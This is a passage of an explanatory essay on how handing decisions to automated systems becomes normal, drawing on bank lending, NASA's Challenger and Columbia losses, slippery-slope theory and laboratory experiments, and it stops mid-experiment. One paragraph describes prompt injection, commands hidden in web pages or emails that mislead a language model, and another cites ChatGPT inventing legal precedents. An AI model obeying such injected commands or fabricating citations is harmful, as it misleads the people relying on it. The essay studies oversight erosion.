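# How Delegating Decisions to Automated Systems Becomes Normal

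## What handing a decision to a machine means, and what a gradual shift would look like

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system make a decision that a person would otherwise make, either on its own or unless a person steps in. Banks do this when software approves a credit card, airlines when an autopilot flies an approach, trading firms when a program buys and sells shares, and social media companies when a classifier takes down a post. People once made all of these decisions and often insisted on doing so.

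There are two competing explanations for how a machine came to make a decision that people used to make. Either the people in charge considered the change and chose it for good reasons, or the expectation that a person should decide weakened through many small steps, none of which looked like giving up that expectation. The outcome is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the change happened.

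### One loan at four stages

A bank could hand its loan decisions to a program in four stages. At the first, a loan officer reads the application and decides. At the second, a scoring program built on the records of past borrowers recommends an answer, but the officer still has to approve or decline. At the third, the program approves by default, and the officer has until, say, the end of the day to stop the loan. At the fourth, the program approves or declines without anyone reviewing the decision.

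People usually describe the officer as "in the loop" at the first two stages, "on the loop" at the third and "out of the loop" at the fourth. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two terms precisely. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the officer falls ill for a week, applications pile up when the officer is a gate, but loans go out as usual when the officer is a switch.

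On a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts at level five only if a human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between these adjacent levels. At level six, the computer acts even if the human doesn't respond.

"Out of the loop" has a less settled meaning. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) reserves the term for systems that need no human intervention, supervision or approval, while *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, applies it to a person who gets a summary afterwards. Baum and Laux would still count someone who reads a weekly log and can adjust the system as "on the loop", but only for later decisions. They also include people who set the system's limits in advance and keep revising them. On their view, a credit committee that adjusts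 the minimum score keeps some control even over fully automatic lending, though it now judges a rule instead of individual applicants.

Real banks run several stages at once. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for examiners with pages dated March 2007, describes systems with an auto-approve range, an auto-decline range, and manual review for some applicants outside both ranges. A bank can therefore delegate more without announcing a new stage, by widening the automatic ranges a few points so that fewer files reach an officer.

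### Who signs and who decides

An officer who must approve every loan is in the loop by definition, even if the officer approves whatever the program recommends. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the outcome.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate. The superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs steeply. The subordinate has a worked-out proposal with probability e. The superior's favourite option is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

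E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

A decision-maker who is informed picks the option she prefers. When she is not informed, she accepts the proposal she is given, because choosing blindly would be worse. For example, a loan officer might have time to study only one file in five, while a program makes a recommendation on every file. The program's recommendations would then determine 80% of the decisions, even though the officer signs every loan.

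The formula also shows how authority can gradually shift to the system with no change in the rules. The gain from studying a little more, before subtracting the effort, is B(1 − αe). Being informed is therefore worth half of B when αe is 0.5, but only a twentieth of B when αe is 0.95. As the recommendations improve, a sensible officer checks less. This doesn't require laziness, but psychologists have also documented automation complacency, where people check too little because a system has usually been right, and automation bias, where they follow a system despite contrary evidence.

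Part of the theory does not apply to machines. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works harder when the boss cannot overrule him, but a scoring program's output does not depend on who has the last word. A program also has no career to advance, though its recommendations can still differ from what its user wants. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, attributes this gap in commercial language models to the vendor, whose training limits which recommendations the system can produce and whose choices the customer cannot undo. Park argues that when such a system also proposes the options, it can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decision. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that machine outputs also gain authority through delegation and organisational procedure, whether or not anyone thinks highly of the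 machine.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, offer a usable test of whether an approval is real. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upward. An officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button fails this test. People who have these powers may still not use them, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a user may keep approving an AI agent's actions while paying only superficial attention. Lawmakers have tried to distinguish real from nominal approval with the idea of meaningful human involvement.

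### The norm that might erode

The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that a person should make, or answer for, a given kind of decision. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office gave a very broad version of this norm, that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

The norm does not depend on people being better at the task. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) offers the opinion that an AI agent may have no right to make a choice even if it predicts the results more accurately than the engineers do, because the project's owners answer for its costs and risks.

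People can answer for decisions they don't make. A bank that approves cards automatically no longer makes those decisions one by one, but its managers still answer to examiners for the losses. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the norm has survived in lending and both be right about the same bank, because one is looking at who answers for the decisions and the other at who makes them.

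Social scientists also separate descriptive norms, or beliefs about what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, or beliefs about what people ought to do. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) cites studies that found a general preference for more human involvement, which is closer to an injunctive norm. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, which is a descriptive norm, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, expressed an injunctive norm that would loosen over time, saying that humans must always be in the loop "at the start" but that companies can "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows.

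The erosion account is right only if both kinds of norm change, starting with practice. People first see that machines usually decide, and later stop thinking this is wrong. If practice changes but people still think it is wrong, the norm still exists and people are breaking it.

### When a change counts as creeping

Creeping normalization is the acceptance of a large change because it came in small steps, each judged against the previous step rather than the starting point. A change has to meet three conditions to count.

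- The steps are small. A bank that dismisses all its loan officers on a Friday has not crept anywhere.
- People judge each step against the last one. They compare a plan to automate loans under $6,000 with the present limit of $5,000, and not with the time when an officer read every file.
- Nobody openly rejects the old norm. If the board's minutes record a decision that loans no longer need a person's approval, the change has an author and a date, however slowly the bank then carries it out.

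Creeping normalization can happen without anyone breaking a rule. This distinguishes it from normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for an organization growing used to departures from its own standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's term to AI companies.

Bank regulators look for a similar gradual shift in lending. The FDIC manual contrasts "prominent decisions" by management to amend lending policy with "more subtle or gradual modifications" in how a bank applies it. For example, a bank might send more of its offers to people with low scores without changing the minimum score. Examiners are supposed to check the bank's log of changes for those that matter "individually or in aggregate", so that someone compares current practice with the starting point. The regulators' concern is credit losses rather than human authority,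 but the same remedy fits the gradual handover of decisions to machines.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 loans a year and its officers review all of them at first. Each year, the bank exempts a tenth of the loans that officers still review.

| Year | Loans still reviewed | Cut against the year before | Cut against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | none | none |
| 1 | 9,000 | 10% | 10% |
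| 3 | 7,290 | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | 5,905 | 10% | 41% |
| 7 | 4,783 | 10% | 52% |
| 10 | 3,487 | 10% | 65% |

After ten years, only 35% of the loans still get a human review, though no step removed more than a tenth of those remaining. A safeguard against exempting more than 15% of the currently reviewed loans in one year would never have stopped the bank, but one against exempting more than a quarter of the original caseload in total would have stopped it in year three.

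Even the officers may not notice the change if applications are growing. If applications rise by about 11% a year, the officers handle the same number of files each year for the whole decade, while their share of the decisions falls by almost two thirds.

### Three rival explanations

The same table would fit a bank that tested the program every year, found that the exempted loans performed well, and extended the exemption on that evidence. This is justified learning, in which a machine gains authority because it has proved better. It is a serious possible explanation in lending, where the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), from the same manual, calls properly designed models "usually more reliable than subjective or judgmental methods".

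*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) turns the idea into a formal policy. The authority an organization gives a recommendation depends mainly on externally validated evidence and risk, not on the system's declared confidence, and adapts as the quality of information changes. Such a policy must be able to reduce a machine's authority as well as increase it, so one test of justified learning is whether people ever got authority back when a machine got worse. The FDIC expects banks to act when a model's performance deteriorates, but the remedies it lists are a narrower market, a newer model or a different cut-off score, and do not include returning decisions to loan officers.

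The second rival explanation is an open decision, in which a board, regulator or legislature debated the matter and chose, leaving a record of when and why. Such a choice is not creep, even if the rollout was slow. The record still needs careful reading, because a board that approved a score as an aid to its loan officers did not approve lending without them.

Competitive and cost pressure also leads firms to delegate, whatever they think of the norm, because holding back is expensive. Suppose a loan takes ten hours of paperwork and one hour of an officer's judgment, so the officer accounts for 9% of the total time. If automation cuts the paperwork to six minutes, the same hour becomes 91% of the total, and any large further saving has to come from the officer's time.

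*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes this happening in AI research itself. As AI agents take over more of the work, the steps that people still hold become bottlenecks, and each further step of automation brings a larger speed-up than the last. The paper cites Anthropic's figures that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. These figures come from one company using its own scale, and the research group that gathered them wants to alert policymakers. The paper also reports that companies have handed over decision-making the least. People still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go calls, and the claim that companies will hand these over too is a forecast.

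Pressure and creeping normalization can occur together, since pressure explains why a firm wants the next step and creeping normalization explains why nobody objects to it. Managers' awareness of the change should differ, however. Managers under pressure may be well aware of how far they have moved and dislike it, while those who moved gradually without noticing would be surprised by the first row of the table.

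### Four signs to look for

The easiest sign to measure is a fall in the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that people change or reject. A fall by itself proves little, because overrides can also decline as people learn how a new system performs. The FDIC notes that overrides may rise when a bank introduces a system, until people have reasonable confidence in it. The override rate therefore has to be compared with the system's error rate. If errors fall from 8% to 4% of cases and overrides fall with them, people may be responding to the system's improvement. If errors stay at 8% while overrides fall to 4%, at least half of the errors are going uncorrected.

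Shrinking review time is ambiguous in the same way, since Aghion and Tirole's rational superior also checks less as proposals improve. It suggests erosion when reviewers spend less time on a file than it takes to read, or when review time falls as fast for hard cases as for easy ones. Loss of skill can make the erosion worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight depends on.

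Dates can show whether a rule was reworded before or after practice changed. When a body decides openly, it changes the rule first and practice follows. Under creeping normalization, officers stop reading applications for small loans, and some time later "an officer shall review each application" becomes "an officer may review". Cost pressure can produce the same sequence, so finding that practice changed first is stronger evidence against an open decision than it is for creeping normalization.

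The last sign is that the burden of justification shifts to the person who overrides the system. When scoring programs were used only for advice, an officer who followed a bad score could expect to be asked, "why didn't you look?" The FDIC now tells examiners to expect management to use overrides "with considerable caution" where a scoring system predicts losses well, and it treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score. This is reasonable, because overrides make it harder to measure how well the scores work. But an officer now has to explain disagreeing with the program, and usually doesn't have to explain agreeing with it.

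## Theories of how small accepted steps move a standard

A loan officer who has to explain every disagreement with a scoring program is in a similar position to the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle was due to fly, the engineers advised NASA not to launch in the expected cold. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance notes in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before, and that it argued its case with the same data it had used to support earlier launches. NASA's managers challenged the inconsistency. Thiokol's senior managers then reversed the advice, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

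The same data could support both answers because NASA had come, over years, to treat a dangerous flaw as acceptable. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance to explain how this happened.

### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

Each booster consisted of segments, and at every joint two rubber rings, a primary and a secondary O-ring, kept the burning gas inside. The designers had not expected the joints to seal poorly, so an eroded ring violated the design specification. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a cycle of five steps that NASA repeated as damage kept turning up:

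1. Engineers inspect a returned booster and find a sign of danger, such as an O-ring that hot gas has eroded.
2. NASA officially acknowledges that the damage may be dangerous.
3. Engineers review the evidence and work out how much damage the joint can tolerate.
4. NASA formally accepts the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

Each safe flight counted as evidence at the next review, which started from whatever the last one had accepted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report Volume I* (2003), compared *Challenger* with the later loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and called the first decision to fly with the flaw a turning point. From then on, engineers read further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Their record of past flights worked like an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures from the design. The design called for no groove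 in the ring at all, but once engineers had shown that a ring could survive a shallow groove, a slightly deeper one was only slightly outside their experience.

NASA's paperwork shows the change. The agency had raised the joint to Criticality 1 on its list of critical parts, then lowered it to 1-R (R for redundant) because it wrongly assumed that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. In the month before *Challenger*'s launch, it marked the problem closed in its reporting system.

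Warnings kept arriving all this time. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both accidents, explains why they did not cause alarm. Many signals were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other signals looked weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Erosion eventually happened so often that it became routine, and the engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working normally.

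A launch in January 1985 shows how a strong warning became a weak one. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of record cold, and engineers later found that the joint had nearly failed, because hot gas had got past the primary ring and reached the secondary. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but they put the work off, partly because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. When it did return a year later, they had no test results to show NASA.

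Vaughan also argues that two features of the organization kept the cycle going. In one, which she calls the culture of production, budgets and deadlines had merged with engineering standards until compromises among them felt normal. NASA stopped flying for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not delay the schedule to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

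The other is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even though nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. But senior administrators depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each level of review built on the conclusions of the level below. The internal safety staff relied on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests, while an outside safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely. A bank's board would be in a similar position if everything it knew about a lending program came from the team that ran it.

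### Following the rules

Vaughan chose *Challenger* because she wanted a case of misconduct. She tells Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official inquiry's report made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger. She then read through a large archive of NASA documents and closely studied the three most controversial rule violations. According to a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". For instance, the inquiry had mistaken NASA's use of waivers, a formal procedure for handling exceptions, for reckless disregard of its requirements.

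The engineers departed from the design specification while obeying the rules for approving departures. Vaughan thinks this made things worse, because following every rule convinced people that they had done all they could for safety. An auditor who checked NASA's compliance with its own procedures would have found little wrong. Such an auditor would also pass a bank whose officers follow this year's review policy, even if that policy has moved far from the one of ten years ago.

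Some people noticed the trend. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions a paper trail of growing concern among the booster engineers, and says that not all of them shared the dominant view in the months before the accident. A standard can therefore shift gradually even when some insiders object, if the people who decide keep judging each case against the last one.

### The same pattern in Columbia's foam

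In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle came apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had been coming loose for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one section of the foam had broken away on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

The shuttle's designers had not predicted foam strikes either, but NASA had always expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them. Because the foam damaged tiles, treating the strikes as one more maintenance cost was a small step. After *Challenger*, NASA had also introduced the label "in-family" for problems within past experience, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. As a result, foam strikes, which were familiar by then, got less attention.

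In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than they had given earlier losses of the same foam. They first scheduled the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after the following flight, which was *Columbia*'s last. While *Columbia* was in orbit, managers required engineers to prove that a foam strike had made the shuttle unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe, so those who wanted to depart from the accepted view again had to justify doing so.

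Replacing the people involved had not prevented this. After *Challenger*, NASA transferred the responsible managers or let them retire early, and it changed many procedures, but budget and schedule pressure returned, and later cuts undid some of the improvements. Vaughan points out that newcomers tend to adopt an accepted practice without questioning it. Those who do object may give in once they hear the reasoning behind it and learn that "this is the way we do it here", so each new group can start from a lower standard.

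The striking match between the two accidents is weaker evidence than it looks. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares them. The downgraded risk ratings and postponed deadlines are documented, but the judgment that they form the same pattern comes mostly from Vaughan, who had already proposed that pattern.

### Drift under pressure

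In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a theory that depends less on how people interpret warnings. He pictured an organization as moving within a space with three edges: economic failure, more work than staff can cope with, and accidents. Managers push away from economic failure and workers push away from overload, and both tend to move the organization toward accidents. In a caption reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), Rasmussen predicted that under strong pressures, "behaviour will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

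In a bank, the cost of reviews would push managers to exempt more loans from review, and a growing pile of files would push officers to spend less time on each. This could happen without either group believing that human review had become less important. They would feel these pressures every day, but nobody would know how little review was too little until losses appeared. Rasmussen's theory combines competitive pressure with the slow, unnoticed movement of creeping normalization, and in his account the two are hard to separate.

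*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The result supports the theory's internal consistency, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions cannot show that real organizations behave this way. In the opinion paper *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024) apply the idea to hospitals. One example is a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, England, where they attribute 30 to 35 deaths between 1991 and 1995 to poor care that continued despite warnings from several whistleblowers. They propose that hospitals treat complaints from patients and families as early signs of drift, since people outside the work culture have not got used to its habits. A bank could treat borrowers' complaints that nobody read their applications in the same way.

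### How one step makes the next one likelier

A successful flight that becomes a precedent is only one way for a first step to lead to a second. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), catalogues many others in legislation and court decisions. It defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. Even if there is a sensible line between A and B, other people may choose not to draw it there.

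The simplest mechanism is that the first step makes a later step cheaper. Volokh imagines a town that votes on putting cameras on its street lamps, and a few years later on adding face recognition and keeping the recordings. A fifth of the voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three-fifths want both. In the last two groups, 30% will vote against anything that requires buying cameras, because of the expense.

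| Voters | Share of the town | Votes for plain cameras | Votes for face recognition, if the town has no cameras | Votes for face recognition, once it has them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Want plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Want face recognition too | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favour | | 56% | 42% | 60% |

The town would reject face recognition if it voted on it at the start, but approves it after buying the cameras, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The people who wanted only plain cameras have thus helped bring about the result they like least.

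Delegation often has the same cost structure. A bank that wants to show its loan officers a recommended answer has to buy or build a scoring program, clean up its records and connect the two. It has then paid for most of what it needs to approve loans automatically. Managers who once thought automatic approval too expensive may now support it without changing their view of whether officers ought to decide. Volokh adds that experience also lowers costs, because an organization that has made its early mistakes on a small version of a project faces less risk from a large one.

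A first step can also change attitudes. People who lack the time to study a question often assume an existing rule has good reasons behind it, a shortcut that Volokh calls the is-ought heuristic. He expects it to matter most where few people hold strong views, where the subject seems to need expertise, and where the public trusts the institution that made the rule. Automated lending could easily meet all three conditions. A customer who learns that a program has approved small loans for years may conclude that someone competent checked that the practice was acceptable.

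People also remember rules as broader than they are. Volokh's example is the camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Some people will take it to mean that the government may photograph anyone breaking a traffic law, and others that it may record anything done in public. Similarly, a bank might let a program approve loans under $5,000 because the possible loss on each is small. A few years later, managers may remember only that the bank lets the program approve loans, and see no reason to keep it to small ones.

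People also judge an option by where it falls among the alternatives. Volokh cites an experiment in which half of the participants preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one, but when the experimenters added an expensive model, participants chose the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Automating half of all loan decisions may sound extreme at a bank that automates none, but moderate at one that already automates a quarter and has a rival that automates all of them.

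People may misjudge how the first step went, too. If a bank introduces automatic approval just before an economic boom, defaults will probably fall, and the program's supporters may credit the program. Volokh warns that this mistake is more likely when a policy's benefits are easier to measure than its harms, or when its supporters evaluate it. A bank can count the hours it saves on reviews, but it will have trouble counting the unusual applicants whom a loan officer would have understood.

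The mechanism closest to creeping normalization is tolerance of small changes. Voters and legislators have limited attention and save it for large proposals. They also dislike seeming petty, so those who would fight a big change let a small one pass. Volokh observes that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series, because the steps are no longer news. A manager who objects to raising the automatic limit from $5,000 to $6,000 risks looking petty and obstructive, and faces the same risk when someone proposes raising it to $7,000.

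A first step can change who has influence. Volokh gives the example of legal marijuana sales, which would create an industry with the money and motive to lobby for legal advertising. Automation could also shrink the group most likely to object. If a bank goes from 200 loan officers to 20, it has fewer people who can explain what their review adds, and a larger technology department whose budget depends on the program.

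Of these mechanisms, only a change of attitude weakens the injunctive norm that humans should have authority over decisions. Lower costs and shifts in influence can lead to full automation without changing anyone's opinion of human judgment. Tolerance of small changes is an intermediate case, because people neither approve of the new practice nor object to it. Evidence that one step led to another therefore does not show that the norm has weakened.

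Volokh stresses that none of these processes is automatic. He points out that creating a police department could lead by stages to a police state, and in some places has, but that societies reasonably accept police. He invented his voting figures to show what could happen, and he calls his predictions about changing attitudes unproven. Psychologists have since tested some slippery slopes in the laboratory.

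### What carries over to delegation

Normalization of deviance strictly applies only where a standard exists, as it does when a bank's policy says that an officer shall review each application. Vaughan could measure each departure from the O-ring's written specification, but many norms that reserve decisions for people were never written down. Few banks ever stated that a person should decide on every loan, because for a long time there was no other way to do it. When a program takes over part of the work, there may be no rule to waive and no exception to record.

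Anyone who studies how far a standard has moved has to choose a baseline, and the choice affects the answer. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, makes a related point about accidents: staff never follow rules to the letter, and what counts as "human error" depends largely on which description of the job an investigator takes as correct. Comparing an automated bank with an ideal officer who read every page will show a steeper decline than comparing it with the officers the bank actually had, who may have skimmed most files.

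Disasters also make drift visible. Without the Challenger explosion, no commission would have collected the documents that Vaughan read, and NASA might still have regarded O-ring erosion as routine. A program that makes loan decisions may never cause a comparable event, because its mistakes fall on one applicant at a time and each applicant sees only a single refusal. Creeping delegation could therefore continue much longer than the drift at NASA before anyone investigated it, and a researcher who looked only in accident reports would miss most of it.

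Studies of disasters make drift look more harmful than it usually is. Vaughan writes that slippery slopes are common in man-made disasters, citing Turner (1978), Snook (2000) and her own book, but all of that evidence comes from cases that ended badly. Learning how often small departures lead to harm would also require evidence from organizations that relaxed a standard without harm, and nobody holds inquiries into those cases. Vaughan acknowledges a version of this problem when she discusses the reforms after *Challenger*. She notes that people looking back from the second accident see the reforms that failed and lose sight of the mistakes that other reforms prevented.

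A deeper objection is that the five-step cycle also describes justified learning. Engineers cannot predict everything about a new machine, so they watch what happens, analyse surprises and revise their expectations. If NASA had grounded the shuttle every time it deviated from its design, it would rarely have flown. A bank that extends an exemption because the exempted loans did well follows the same steps, and may be right to do so.

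How much an organization can learn this way depends on how informative its successes are. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal failure. A vehicle that fails on average once in 25 flights would still have about a 38% chance of completing 24 in a row, so the record could not rule out that the shuttle was very dangerous. A bank that has made 10,000 automatic loans can learn much more, because if they default at 6% instead of the usual 3%, it will see about 600 defaults instead of 300. But it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

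O-rings exist to hold gas, so a ring that holds gas is doing its job. But the human-authority norm does not rest on who performs better, so even perfect data on loan performance cannot prove that no person needs to decide. Delegation can creep when a bank treats good loan performance as that proof, a mistake that has no equivalent in the O-ring case.

The usual reply to the objection about learning is that an organization should keep making exceptions but check them against the original standard as well as the latest one. NASA adopted something like this after *Columbia*. Vaughan describes a new engineering center whose job included reviewing recurring problems, back to the start of the shuttle program, that engineers had judged harmless. She doubted it would have enough influence to overturn long-accepted judgments while the pressure to launch continued.

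A bank could do the same by sending a random sample of its automatically approved loans to officers each year and comparing their decisions and the later losses with those from when officers reviewed every loan. If the program does better, the bank can change its written standard and record the date and reason. The original standard may well have been wrong, so the bank need not return to it. The check turns a series of small exceptions into an open decision, but it only works if someone still has the original standard and enough officers still know how to apply it.

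### Applications to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that build products on large language models. These models do not follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can mislead them by hiding commands in a web page or email that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Willison (2025), *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the core of Rehberger's essay, which argues that more and more systems let a model's output trigger consequential actions without a check. He says that because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies relax or drop human oversight and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security.

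The point about evidence is sound, and the shuttle's 24 flights illustrate it too. It is stronger here because an attacker can wait until a system controls something valuable, so a year without attacks is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The argument fits Vaughan's theory less closely. Willison summarises the theory as organizations getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but Vaughan found people who followed them carefully. NASA reviewed the O-rings repeatedly and still reached the wrong answer. Companies that skip review because "it worked last time" are closer to automation complacency. They need to start checking, whereas NASA needed to check against something other than its last decision.

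Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses imperial China as a model for AI-assisted government. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. No one person could read all the reports from the provinces, so a body of secretaries, the Grand Secretariat, began reading them and attaching a draft reply to each on a slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve a draft, in red ink, or write a different answer. According to an official history of the dynasty that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

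Niu argues that AI systems which draft memos and decisions put officials in the position of an emperor who is handed draft replies to approve, because approving a draft takes much less time than replacing it. Suppose approving takes one minute, writing a new reply takes thirty, and 100 documents arrive each day. An emperor who approves everything finishes in an hour and 40 minutes. Rewriting just ten of the replies adds almost five hours. This goes beyond Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior who knows enough picks the better option. Niu's emperor may see that a draft is poor and still sign it, because he has no time to write a better one.

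Fear of blame also encourages officials to defer to the system. Niu writes that an official who overrides it and is wrong carries the full responsibility, while one who follows it can point to its reliability. One of Niu's modern examples is the 2023 US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The draft looked professional, and checking it would have meant repeating the research. But the fabrication was discovered and the lawyer was penalized, so the case also shows that an opponent and a judge can catch errors that the person who signed missed.

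The Ming example does not quite show authority eroding by small steps, because it began with an open decision to concentrate power. That decision had the unplanned effect of moving the real work to the secretaries. A legislature could do something similar today by requiring a human signature on every decision without paying for people to read them. The emperor habitually approved everything, perhaps because the secretaries controlled him, or perhaps because they had learned what he wanted and drafted accordingly. A very low override rate for an AI system has the same two possible explanations.

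Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024, and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu interprets this as a sign that such governments handle failures internally before the public hears of them. The figures are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that capable governments have fewer failures, and Niu says the analysis does not measure how safe the systems are. If Niu's interpretation is right, however, the governments most able to carry out a gradual handover will also have the fewest public failures that might expose it.

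## Experiments on gradual change and on how common practice becomes approved practice

If creeping normalization is real, people should accept a large change more often when it comes in small steps than when it comes all at once. Several teams have tested this in the laboratory, mostly with cheating and bribery, by leading one group to the change gradually and presenting it to another all at once, and their results conflict.

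### Watchdogs and jars of pennies

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave people a job like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, a participant saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of how much money it held. The participant either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that it was within 10% of the truth. Approving an estimate earned 4% of its value, but a computer checked one approval in ten and fined the participant $5 if the estimate was outside that range. Approving an estimate of $14 for a jar that held $10 therefore earned 56 cents, while the average fine was 50 cents.

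The jars always held about $10. Half of the 76 participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From that round on, both groups saw the same estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

Three follow-up experiments examined why the gradual group approved more often. In one, 74 people reviewed estimates for 12 rounds and then valued the last four jars themselves, with pay for accuracy. The gradual group's answers averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which suggests that the gradual group had partly believed the inflated figures. In another, with 148 people, some participants received a flat fee and gained nothing by approving, yet the gradual group still approved more (31% against 16%). In the last, 65 people earned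 $1 for each correct verdict, and the approval rates were 19% in the gradual group and 3% in the abrupt group.

These figures are no longer reliable evidence. Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about the origin of the paper's data, records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. In a February 2025 message on the page, he reports taking part in a direct replication of one representative experiment, which did not confirm the original result.

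Gino's other work is also in doubt. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a 2023 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson began to set out evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino had co-authored. The Atlantic reported that an internal Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those four papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing. Harvard fired Gino in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. None of this proves that the penny-jar data are false, and the failed replication is the better reason to set the result aside.

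The design also had a weakness that would matter even if the result held up. The gradual group's estimates were already more than 10% too high by round 4, so that group had seen seven inflated estimates before round 11, while the abrupt group had seen none. The gradual group may have approved more simply because it was used to high figures, whether or not they had risen gradually. Participants also got no feedback, so they could reasonably treat the estimates as information about the jars. A loan officer who gradually adopts a scoring program's idea of a risky borrower may be learning in the same way, whether or not the program is reliable.

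### People who take the steps themselves

David Welsh and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments on cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers, and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group got nothing for two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For a third, gradual group, the rate rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Hidden codes linked the worksheets to the answer sheets, so the researchers could tell who had taken too much.

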